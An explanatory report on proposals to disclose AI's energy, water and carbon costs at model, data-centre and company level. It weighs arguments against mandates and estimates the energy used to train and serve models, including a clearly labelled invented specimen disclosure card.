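| | UN initiative | FLOP and query thresholds | AI Act amendments | Watershed's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Major AI companies | Large training runs and services | Model and system providers | Any willing developer |
| Training | Not specified | Energy of pre-training | Yes, but the emphasis is on use | Emissions per token |
| Water | Yes | No | Yes | Optional, on-site only |
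| Timing | Not specified | Quarterly for services | Yearly totals | Renewal within two quarters |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |

### A right to a greener model

Ebert and colleagues think information is of limited use to people who have no alternative, so they also propose new rights for users. Someone signing up for an AI service could choose to always use its "green model", the provider's model with the best energy rating that can still produce the required kind of output, such as text or video. Reasoning would stay off until the user switched it on, and the switch would show how much extra energy it would use. People could also permanently turn off AI summaries in search engines and unnecessary AI features in other software.

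The proposal for AI feature settings uses an idea from contract law, the "penalty default". A default that disfavors the side that knows more gives that side a reason to explain what the alternative offers. If AI summaries were off by default, for example, Google would have to persuade people that they are worth switching on.

The definition of a green model leaves out whether the model can do the job. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per attempt and succeeds at a hard task one time in ten, while a large one uses 1 Wh and always succeeds. The small model would use an average of 2 Wh to finish the task, twice as much as the large one. Energy per completed task would be a better basis for the rating, but Bistline and colleagues note that no auditable measure of output quality currently exists.

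### A specimen disclosure

The ten lines below would satisfy most of these proposals, but they leave out land use, which only the UN initiative requests. On release day, a developer could fill in the training line and the energy per token from its logs and trial runs. It could report actual use only after the first full quarter, so the specimen shows a card after its first update. Multiplying the mean energy per task by the number of tasks gives the stated total of 33 GWh, while using the medians would give only 12 GWh.

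**Illustration only: the model is imaginary and all the figures are invented.**

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and dates | Model A; measured July to September 2026; valid until March 2027 |
| 2. Measurement boundary | All servers, idle machines, cooling and power conversion; PUE 1.10 |
| 3. Energy per 1,000 tokens | Input 0.44 Wh; output 1.32 Wh |
| 4. Energy per task | Chat answer: median 0.3 Wh, mean 0.9 Wh. Coding-agent task: median 60 Wh, mean 150 Wh |
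| 5. Use during the quarter | 20 billion chat answers, 8% from a cache; 100 million coding-agent tasks; 33 GWh in total |
| 6. Location and power | Virginia, United States; grid electricity at 282 g per kWh; no on-site generation |
| 7. Emissions from use | 9,300 tonnes location-based; 4,650 tonnes market-based; making the hardware adds 0.02 kg per million tokens |
| 8. Water | 3.6 million litres on site; 66 million litres at power stations |
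| 9. Training | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30 GWh for the final run; 45 GWh for experiments and failed runs; 21,200 tonnes in total location-based, 10,600 tonnes market-based |
| 10. Outside checks | Three stars out of five on an independent energy benchmark; auditor's statement covering lines 3 to 9 |

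## The case for reporting by data centre or company, and the case against a mandate

Many people who want AI's environmental costs published would start with figures for data centres or whole companies instead of models. Ebert and colleagues reviewed eleven jurisdictions and found that environmental regulation of AI already applies mainly to data centres. Other people oppose mandatory reporting at any of these levels.

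### Harm to particular places

Because data centres cluster, they can use a very large share of a city's electricity while using a modest share of the world's. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, expect data centres to use 3 to 4 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, but put their share of local demand at 42 percent in Frankfurt and nearly 80 percent in Dublin. Efficiency ratios don't capture these local effects. *Beyond PUE* (2026) points out that a data centre with an excellent PUE may still draw drinking water from an already stressed aquifer. The paper proposes a recurring audit of each site, perhaps every quarter, covering energy efficiency, water, carbon and power sources, legal compliance and local disclosure.

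Air pollution can be more local still. The NAACP (2026), an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the company's Colossus 2 data centre. It alleges that xAI runs them without an air permit. A federal court has let the case go ahead (Ireland, 2026), which does not settle whether xAI broke the law. The suit is about permits rather than disclosure, but people in Southaven need to know how many turbines are running and what they emit, and nobody could work that out from the energy Grok uses per answer.

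Officials also decide site by site who pays for power and water. Utilities use data centres' own demand projections to decide whether to build power lines and plants, and they often pass the cost on to households. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) to require yearly public reports from data centres (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The reports would cover each site's hourly, annual and peak consumption, the rates it pays, and the cost of any grid upgrades it triggers. Three weeks earlier, seven technology companies had promised the White House that they would pay for their own power supply, and the senators want data to check that promise.

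The US energy department has made a related request of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the department wants continuous tracking of whether each large project opens, shrinks or falls through, so that the customers whose demand requires new power plants pay for them. Water can also be managed project by project. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centres and public water systems, cites agreements in which Lebanon, Indiana, allocated separate supplies to a hospital, an Eli Lilly project and others.

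Grid operators have a more urgent need, because data centres can disconnect from the grid all at once. The main example in *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) is from Virginia, where voltage fluctuations caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators. That left a surplus of electricity on the grid, and operators had to cut output from power stations quickly to prevent wider outages. Operators usually learn a site's peak demand when it applies for a connection, but not how its demand changes from second to second. Training can make demand jump or fall in under a second, as the system alternates between computing and saving its progress. Inference is steadier and follows users' daily routines. Maksimov therefore wants Congress to make every site report its electricity use by component and by workload, separating training from inference.

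Hourly figures would also help planners judge how flexible a site's power use can be. Tanner and colleagues describe a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software slowed or paused less urgent jobs during grid stress, cutting the site's power draw by 25 percent for three hours. An annual total for the building, or for any model running in it, would not have shown this drop.

EIA is moving towards a national survey. It began with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia region, where EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centres. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), on 27 November EIA proposed a yearly form for every data centre with at least one megawatt of computing capacity. It expects 1,400 responses, each taking just under nine hours and costing about $830. EIA did not say in the notice whether filing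 would be compulsory, but it had told the senators in April that the pilots would help it choose questions for a mandatory survey.

The EIA would publish only aggregate figures. These would help national forecasters, but a town negotiating with a developer would still have to get the figures for its own site elsewhere. The EU's system has the same weakness. The strongest argument for site-level reporting is that harm is local, but that argument supports publishing figures for each site, which neither scheme provides for.

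### Limits of site figures

In *AI and the environment*, Andy Masley, a blogger and former physics teacher, calls the panic over local impacts "just a panic", though he accepts that data centres strain local grids more than some other buildings do. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he draws a comparison with a stadium and a coffee shop. The stadium uses more because it serves far more people at once. This is a fair point about efficiency, but a grid operator still has to meet the stadium's full demand.

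A more technical objection is that much of a data centre's effect on water occurs elsewhere. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) models how power stations respond to a new data centre. Moving the data centre can relieve one river basin without reducing total water consumption, because the extra electricity may be generated in another. The study recommends reporting depletion for each small basin, and for periods shorter than a year. An operator could measure its own withdrawals but would need data from the grid to report the rest.

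The splits that Maksimov and the senators propose (training from inference, AI from ordinary cloud services) would partly address the complaint that site figures hide differences between models. If a site were used only to train one model for a whole quarter, its report would be close to a model-level disclosure.

### Company totals

Company-wide reporting has different supporters, such as Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's air regulator, who told Marketplace that she hopes published figures will push companies to clean up. Current reports may not be detailed enough to do that. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 large data-centre operators, in which only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's, and only Google disclosed how much its AI hardware used.

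Company totals have a clear advantage over figures for individual models because nobody has to decide which model a failed experiment belongs to. According to Ebert and colleagues, final training runs took only 5.7 percent of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget, while research and development took 64.5 percent.

Ownership complicates reporting. Tanner and colleagues note that specialist firms, often with private-equity backing, build many data centres and lease them to the big technology companies. The landlord may have the meter readings while the tenant decides what runs there.

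### Small individual cost

Not everyone whose arguments are used against a mandate opposes one. The California Chamber of Commerce has opposed actual rules and welcomed the court ruling against the state's Scope 3 reports. Masley and Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the publication Our World in Data, were instead discussing whether people should feel guilty about using a chatbot.

Masley estimates that one query causes 0.28 grams of emissions, assuming it uses 0.3 Wh and including training, hardware and data transmission, among other things. An average American causes about 150,000 times as much in a day. The electricity for one query would cost about $0.00005 at household rates in Washington, DC. Ritchie, in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, also found the footprint very small compared with most other things people do. Willison considers Ritchie a better authority on this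 than Masley or himself.

This argument counts against a mandate only if such small amounts do not justify a law. A critic could also say that a star rating beside every chat window would encourage people to worry about the wrong thing, since skipping a flight would do more for the climate.

Masley's calculation holds up well for ordinary chat, but it doesn't settle what companies should report. His formula multiplies energy per prompt by the number of prompts to get total energy, and companies rarely publish the number of prompts. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* calls individual use "a rounding error" but regards the total as the more sensible concern. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) agrees that there is little sense in discouraging people from using ChatGPT, but thinks governments may need to make AI companies report their electricity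 use, water use and power sources.

Heavy users of coding agents can also use much more electricity than people who chat. Transformer puts an American household's electricity use at about 30 kWh a day. A thousand chat queries at 0.3 Wh each would add 1 percent to that. Ten coding-agent tasks a day, at Bahi's reference value of 150 Wh each, would add 5 percent, and a programmer may delegate many more than ten.

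Masley would arguably benefit from more disclosure. His water estimate relies on the study Google published, and he has no official figures for newer models to cite against alarming estimates. Ebert and colleagues repeat an outside estimate of 18 Wh for a medium-length GPT-5 prompt, 60 times his assumption, and only OpenAI can say which is closer.

### Trade secrets

A rival that knows which chips a developer uses can work out the amount of computing in a training run from the energy it used. The rival could then estimate how much of a new model's improvement came from a larger run and how much from better methods, and perhaps guess the budget for the next one. This is a serious objection to publishing the energy of a single recent run, but a much weaker one to publishing energy per task, which reveals little about a model's design.

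Regulators can protect such secrets by collecting figures without publishing them. The EU's AI Act already requires officials who receive a developer's energy data to keep it confidential. Ebert and colleagues object that researchers and the public then learn nothing. As a compromise, a developer could publish a range, such as 20 to 50 GWh, or wait a year before giving the exact figure. A delay would reduce the figure's value to rivals more than its value to climate researchers, but buyers would get it too late.

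EU rules already keep all figures for individual data centres confidential, as companies had asked. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording for this in early 2024. The European Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal, and its first draft did provide for publication only "in aggregated form". Microsoft says it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

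AlgorithmWatch attacked the clause in *Copy, paste, govern*, and Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to remove it. Kristina Irion, an information lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, told Joyner and Schmidt that authorities should judge case by case what deserves protection. That seems right, because a site's yearly water use reveals far less to a competitor than the energy used in one training run, and a blanket rule treats them alike.

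Sources close to the Commission gave another reason for secrecy, that operators might stop reporting if the figures became public. Publication could conceivably have made compliance worse, but even with secrecy, only 36 percent of eligible data centres have reported so far, and the Commission considers only 80 percent of their data reliable.

### Different workloads

A developer whose customers write software with agents will have higher average energy use per request than one whose customers ask for recipes, even if its model is more efficient at both. The average can also rise because a model improves and people trust it with longer jobs. Energy use varies widely across models and tasks. In the December 2025 ranking from Hugging Face's AI Energy Score project, the gap between the most and least efficient entries was 342,822-fold, up from 61,848-fold in February.

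Much of that gap comes from comparing unlike tasks, which is unnecessary. Developers already publish dozens of benchmark scores because no single one describes a model, and they could report energy for several standard tasks in the same way. Agreeing on the tasks and on what to measure is harder. Tanner and colleagues report that a working group at the IEEE, an engineering body, is developing a standard, P7100, for measuring the environmental impact of training and inference separately from that of other computing. For data centres, by contrast, the international ISO/IEC 30134 series already defines measures of energy and water efficiency.

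If lawmakers wrote a single reporting unit into a statute today, they might choose a bad one, and it would be slow to change. That is a reason to start with reporting by site, or to let a regulator update the list of tasks. It is a weak reason to wait for a perfect standard, because companies have little incentive to finish one if nobody will require it.

### Avoided emissions

Masley thinks most of AI's effect on the environment will come from what people do with it. His analogy is Google Maps, whose servers matter far less to the climate than the driving routes it suggests. If he is right, a disclosure that covered only electricity would leave out most of the effect. For example, if a model used 1 GWh to plan deliveries and saved 10 GWh of fuel, its system card would show only the 1 GWh used.

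Masley adds that Google Maps, his own example, might also encourage more driving. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that AI could produce savings, but that nobody knows whether they will be real or large enough to offset the data centres. Measuring the savings requires guessing what would have happened without the model. The developer, the delivery firm and the maker of the routing software could also each claim the same 10 GWh.

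Developers can publish such estimates alongside their energy use and state their assumptions. Uncertainty about the savings is no reason to withhold the energy figures, which a meter can record and which anyone would need before calculating a net benefit.

### Price and efficiency

Computing costs money, so companies already try to use less of it. Tanner and colleagues note that data-centre workloads nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019 while the sector's power demand stayed roughly flat. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold without a law requiring it. On this view, competition already does a good job of limiting energy use, and a mandate would add paperwork.

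Electricity, however, is a very small part of what customers pay. At Watershed's example value of 1.2 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, and the household rate that Masley uses, the electricity costs about $0.0002. Anthropic charges $0.04 for that many tokens from its latest model. Claude may use more electricity than the example, but even ten times as much would be only 5 percent of the price. Developers have a stronger motive than customers to save electricity, because methods that need less computing also free scarce chips. But that motive does not lead them to choose a site with a cleaner grid or in a wetter river basin if another site is cheaper. And if households pay for part of the grid upgrades, the developer does not pay the full cost of its electricity.

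Efficiency can also make a service cheaper and attract so much more use that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Ebert and colleagues see some evidence of it in AI but concede that it is hard to prove without more data from developers. They point out that Google's Scope 1 and 2 emissions, as reported in 2025, were 241 percent above their 2019 level despite better hardware and software. Those totals cover everything Google does, so AI's part in the increase is unclear. An opponent could fairly reply that a carbon tax would address the problem more directly than a line in a system card.

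### Crowding out safety reporting

Preparing a system card takes staff time just before a launch, when safety teams are busiest. Adding environmental costs to the card would take some of that time, and journalists might write about the water figure and miss a worrying safety test result.

The political risk may be greater. Ebert and colleagues report that America's financial regulator has stopped enforcing federal climate disclosure rules under the second Trump administration. If one statute required both climate and safety reporting, legislators who oppose climate reporting might repeal or block both.

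This objection is mostly hypothetical. Meta already reports training emissions in a few lines of its model cards, and ten lines on energy would add little to the more than 200 pages of Anthropic's September card. The political part of the objection is more plausible, but it applies more to carbon than to electricity. Warren and Hawley, who agree on very little, jointly asked for mandatory energy data because they were worried about household bills. Requiring electricity figures in a safety law may therefore be politically safer than requiring carbon figures.

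A separate environmental annex, due a few months after launch, would address most of the objection, but it would come too late for buyers who choose a model on release day.

### Points in dispute

The three positions depend on different answers to several factual questions:

- Do costs vary more between models or between places? Both can matter about equally: the 30-fold average gap in energy between models with and without reasoning is close to the 35-fold gap in emissions between coal power and hydroelectricity.
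- Can engineers define tasks on which energy figures for different models are comparable? Model-level reporting needs this, but site and company totals do not.
- Who would act on the figures? Supporters of model-level reporting expect buyers to, and supporters of site reporting expect regulators and residents to. Opponents think that cost already does the work.
- How much would rivals learn from the energy of a training run, and for how long would the information be useful to them?
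- Are AI's savings elsewhere large enough to change the overall balance, and can anyone measure them?

The legal disputes are narrower. One in Europe is whether the confidentiality clause for data centres breaches the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, told Schmidt and Joyner that it clearly does. Another is whether the AI Act covers inference at all. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to document the computation used for inference, but Ebert and colleagues note that the underlying provision refers only to the "process for development".

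In the United States, a 1974 law lets EIA demand data from anyone who owns or operates a facility with major energy consumption. The law plainly covers data-centre owners but may not cover a developer that only rents machines. Companies may also argue that compulsory publication violates their right to free speech, an objection that would apply to figures for models, sites and companies alike.

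## How much energy it takes to develop and train a model

Without a rough idea of how much energy training uses, it is hard to judge what disclosing the amount would reveal to rivals or whether a law should require it. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a figure, so outsiders estimate the electricity used from the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The estimate covers only that run, but most of the computing used to develop a model happens in other runs.

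### From operations to gigawatt-hours

A chip in training achieves only part of its top speed, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Engineers call the achieved share its utilisation. The conversion uses the achieved speed:

> chip-hours = operations ÷ (achieved operations per second per chip × 3,600)
>
> energy = chip-hours × power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling

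A training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, the run uses about 97 GWh, enough to supply about 8,900 American households for a year at 30 kWh a day each.

These values suit Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak but slower connections. The example therefore assumes 40 percent utilisation. That is on the high side. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800s, and at those rates the same run would use 112 to 262 GWh.

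The power figure is better supported. For *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Morrison, Smith and Strubell metered H100s during training. Their results work out at 1.35 kWh per chip-hour for the larger of two models once servers and cooling are added. Llopis-Garcia cites a direct reading of 7.92 kW for a whole eight-chip H100 server. With his allowance for cooling, that comes to 1.19 kW per chip, or 83 GWh for the example, excluding the network between servers.

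Morrison and colleagues' data can also be used to check the whole conversion. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. Their larger model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 6 trillion tokens, so it needed about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. Training took 1.05 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that run's energy per operation, 10²⁶ operations would take 124 GWh, so 97 GWh is somewhat low for H100s. It may be too high for newer hardware. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, enough to halve the energy in about two years.

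Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is the company's own figure. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since clarified that the count includes tuning after the main stage of training. The largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only most of the models.

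*Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, lists two older models, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 at 6 × 10²⁵. At the example's values, these would take about 490 and 61 GWh. Epoch AI also compares the energy of Grok 4's final training with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans. If that meant household electricity, it would be under 20 GWh, far too little for a run of that size. If it means all energy, including fuel for cars and heating, it is roughly 300 GWh, which is reasonably close to the 490 GWh estimate.

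### One developer's whole pipeline

Morrison and colleagues published the most detailed account so far of the work surrounding a final training run. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory where two of them work. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and each size has an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons at length before answering.

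They recorded the power of each H100 more than once a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The data centre's operator and its electricity supplier in Texas provided the PUE, the carbon intensity (0.332 kg per kWh) and the water use at power stations (1.29 litres per kWh). The cooling system recirculates its water, so they counted no water use on site.

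| Part of the work | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Water (m³) | Development's share of the stage's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 1,727 | 573 | 2,227 | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data and long documents | 76 | 25 | 98 | 97.5% |
| Tuning on example answers | 29 | 10 | 37 | 92.9% |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 97.1% |
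| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 38 | 148 | 92% |
| **All final runs** | **1,947** | **647** | **2,512** | |
| Development: experiments and failed runs | 8,300 | 2,757 | 10,714 | |
| Generating training data | 2,030 | 675 | 2,621 | |
| Making the hardware | Not given | 172 | 40 | |
| **Total** | **12,300** | **4,251** | **15,887** | |

The first five rows cover only final runs, except for the last column, which compares them with the experiments at the same stage. The energy figures for development and data generation are derived from the published emissions.

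Development took 82.2 percent of the H100 chip-hours, so Morrison and colleagues warn that a figure for the final training runs alone understates the impact about fivefold. That comparison excludes the computing used to generate training data. With that computing included, the total energy was 6.3 times that of the final runs.

The data-generation figure is the least reliable in the table. That work ran on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, and Morrison and colleagues assumed 200 watts per processor. Their totals match what the Texas values for cooling, carbon and water would produce, so the real emissions could differ noticeably.

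A final-run figure also misrepresents where the energy goes. Pretraining accounts for 89 percent of the energy of the final runs, but only about half of all H100 chip-hours when experiments are included. Testing data mixtures for the second stage took 2.4 million chip-hours, more than all the final runs combined. Each added stage brings its own failures and settings to test. In an earlier study of models with simpler training, Morrison and other colleagues found that development took only about half of the computing.

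Training a model to reason takes additional energy. The 32-billion-parameter Think model shared some training stages with Instruct. Its separate tuning after those stages took 98 MWh, 17 times as much as Instruct's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to practice problems, a program scores them, and the training software uses the scores to adjust the model. Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and writing them used 87 percent of the 98 MWh.

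The simple conversion is also less reliable for this stage. The chips that adjusted the model sat idle about three quarters of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with more than 600 in pretraining. Multiplying their hours by 1.4 kW would overstate their energy about threefold for the larger Think model. Estimating energy from a count of operations would understate it, because chips perform far fewer operations per second while the model is generating answers. If a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in the example were reinforcement learning, at 10 percent utilisation and 1.25 kW per chip, the total would rise from 97 to about 123 GWh.

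### Development at frontier companies

Olmo 3's larger model took about 1 percent of the operations in the example, and a frontier company might divide its computing differently. Denain and Wu looked at spending instead of energy, comparing the estimated cost of final training runs with what three companies spent on computing for research and development. OpenAI's figures are for 2024, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents for their share sales.

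| Company | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied multiplier | Applied to 97 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 1,010 GWh |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 790 GWh |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 430 GWh |

The last column is only a rough guide. Companies also pay for idle chips, which use less electricity, so a multiplier in dollars probably overstates the multiplier in energy. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Morrison and colleagues think these results support their own figure of 82.2 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but Morrison and colleagues measured one family of models, while Denain and Wu's totals include basic research and unreleased models.

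The term "final run" has become less clear. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also use larger models to teach smaller ones and generate much of their training data. Existing rules often exclude that computation.

A customer who wants to include development in a carbon account needs another ratio, the energy of all development divided by the energy of serving users. Llopis-Garcia found three estimates:

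- 0.67, from Google's machine-learning energy use in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021
- 1.5, which the Sustainable AI Group, a research organisation, adopted from estimates of Anthropic's spending in 2025 and an interview about how frontier laboratories divide their chips
- 2.5, from Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending in 2024

Development would make up 40 percent of the combined energy on the first estimate and 71 percent on the last. Only Google's ratio comes from energy data, and it predates ChatGPT. The Anthropic figure relies partly on what Epoch AI inferred, from a reported profit margin, that the company spent on serving users. Llopis-Garcia calculates that including all development multiplies a customer's reported emissions by 1.5 to 2.9 for a mid-sized model on an average grid, depending on the ratio. He sensibly keeps development emissions on a separate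 line.

His main figure, which includes only final training spread over all the tokens a model processes in its lifetime, isn't much more certain. For the largest models, he divides Meta's disclosed emissions for Llama 3.1 405B by a token volume extrapolated from an OpenAI coding model's first three weeks, because no company has published both numbers for the same model.

### How accurate outside estimates are

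Wang and colleagues used the same conversion in their estimates for open models, but also allowed for restarts and lost time and applied a carbon intensity for each region. They tested the method on 292 models whose developers had disclosed total training emissions. After they removed unreliable disclosures and trimmed the extremes, about 74 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82 percent within a factor of three. The median error was 32 percent. Including the trimmed models would lower the 74 percent figure only slightly.

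The method's estimates are accurate enough for adding up emissions across thousands of models, but not for choosing between two similar ones. It gives 8,176 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with the 8,930 Meta disclosed, and 1,010 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with the 1,900 Meta disclosed.

The test is also weaker than it looks because many disclosures are themselves calculations. Morrison and colleagues point out that Meta, in its reports on its Llama models, assumed that chips ran at full power throughout, so a match with Meta's figures mainly shows that two similar calculations agree. Comparisons with logged energy are more informative, and their results are mixed. The estimate for BLOOM, an open research model, was 25 tonnes, against 24.7 based on logged energy, but the estimate for OLMoE, an earlier Allen Institute model, was 30 tonnes against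 18.

Wang and colleagues give average emissions of 0.14 tonnes per exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) for models that are not adaptations of others, but the intended unit is almost certainly 10²¹ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would mean emissions of more than 5 million tonnes at the published rate and about 5,600 tonnes with the corrected unit.

None of this tests the method on closed models, whose developers usually don't publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. The test also covers only final training runs, so an estimate could match a disclosure exactly and still leave out most of the energy used to develop the model.

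### Power drawn by the largest runs

In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the largest training run up to August 2026 at over 100 MW, about twenty times the power for GPT-3 in 2020. The energy used also depends on how long the run lasts. At 100 MW, a run of 100 days uses 240 GWh and one of nine months uses about 660 GWh. Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it expects little economic reason for runs to exceed nine months.

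A twentyfold rise in six years is a little over 60 percent a year. That is slower than the yearly doubling Epoch AI reported as of 2025, either because growth has slowed or because the data lack the largest recent runs. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. If today's largest run draws 100 to 200 MW, reaching even the low end would require power to more than double every year. The forecast now looks high, unless companies are already training at a scale that no outsider has estimated.

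### The most useful single disclosure

If a developer that publishes nothing were to disclose one figure, the best would be the metered energy used by all its development computing over a stated period, including final runs, failed experiments and data generation. Outsiders would no longer have to guess the number of operations, the energy per operation or the development multiplier. Under the assumptions above, the energy per operation can vary about threefold and the multiplier more than twofold.

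Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers at least report how much energy they used on development as a multiple of the energy used for the final run. That would help with Meta, which already publishes emissions for final runs. It would help much less with Anthropic or OpenAI, whose final-run figures are unknown.

A yearly energy total would also reveal less to rivals than the energy used in one recent training run. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish how it allocates its computing, so it evidently does not regard every such figure as secret. Readers could combine those shares with an energy total to make a fair estimate of how much energy went to research. The total would have to exclude the energy used to serve users, or list it separately, to avoid the ambiguity in Mistral's life-cycle analysis.

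## How much energy a model uses in service, and whether models can be compared by it

Published figures for the energy a deployed model uses per request differ enormously. A buyer comparing two models needs to know how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the measurement methods.

### Estimates on a common boundary

Bahi drew the 134 estimates in *TokWatt* from 13 sources published between 2023 and 2026. To compare them, Bahi chose one measurement boundary that includes whole servers, cooling and power conversion but excludes idle machines and manufacture. Bahi multiplied estimates that count only accelerators by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure per prompt to its accelerator figure, and estimates that leave out the building by 1.13, a typical PUE. The other 110 of the 132 usable estimates stay as published. Google's full figure includes idle machines, so 1.72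 is slightly too high for this boundary, but it affects only three estimates.

These adjustments matter less than the choice of which estimates to compare. The 33 adjusted estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a hundredfold difference. The lowest is for an open model with eight billion parameters, and the highest is a 2023 calculation based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. Bahi's reference value is the median of seven estimates for the large models behind popular assistants. Five of those seven, which describe ChatGPT, Gemini or a typical large service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Their agreement is reassuring, but only Google's comes from measurements of a working service. OpenAI published its figure without explaining the method, and outside researchers calculated the other three.

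| Task | Reference value | Range | Estimates used | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 10 | 2 |
| Short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Coding-agent task | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1 | 1 |

The figures become less reliable towards the bottom of the table. Nine of the ten estimates for a reasoning answer come from a single modelling study. The video estimates cover only open models and differ more than 200-fold. For a coding-agent task, one analyst took token counts from logs of personal use and multiplied them by an assumed amount of energy per token. The range for that task looks narrow only because it includes no other analyst's estimate.

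### From one answer to a billion users

Bahi also gives a simple rule for turning these figures into demand on the grid. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, together they use E gigawatt-hours a day. Dividing by 24 hours gives the average power:

> average power in gigawatts = E ÷ 24

If a billion people each requested ten short answers a day, they would use 3.4 Wh per person, or 0.14 GW in total. If each instead delegated one task a day to a coding agent, they would use 150 Wh per person, or 6.25 GW in total, which is about a tenth of the average power that Bahi derives from a Gartner forecast for all data centres in 2026. A billion people are unlikely to delegate coding work every day, but ten million programmers who each delegated ten tasks a day would draw 0.63 GW, more than four times as much as the billion people requesting short answers.

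By the same figures, the 97 GWh training run in the earlier example uses as much energy as about 285 billion short answers. A billion people asking ten questions a day would use that much in four weeks. If each of them delegated one coding task a day instead, they would use that much in under 16 hours.

The rule requires the mean energy per request, which can be well above the median. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models on H100s. They also estimated that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 GWh, or 0.7 Wh each, rising to 1.7 GWh if one query in ten were much longer than usual. At 0.7 Wh per query, ten queries a day from each of a billion people would draw an average of 0.29 GW, twice the figure above.

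### Scores set against energy

None of these estimates shows whether one model can do the same work as another with less energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on 86 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used seven benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools, and six hardware platforms ranging from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight H100s.

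Yang and Armour kept a queue of requests waiting so the chips were always busy, which engineers call saturated serving, and measured energy use with the chips' own sensors. Many of the models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, and Yang and Armour treated each mode as a separate configuration.

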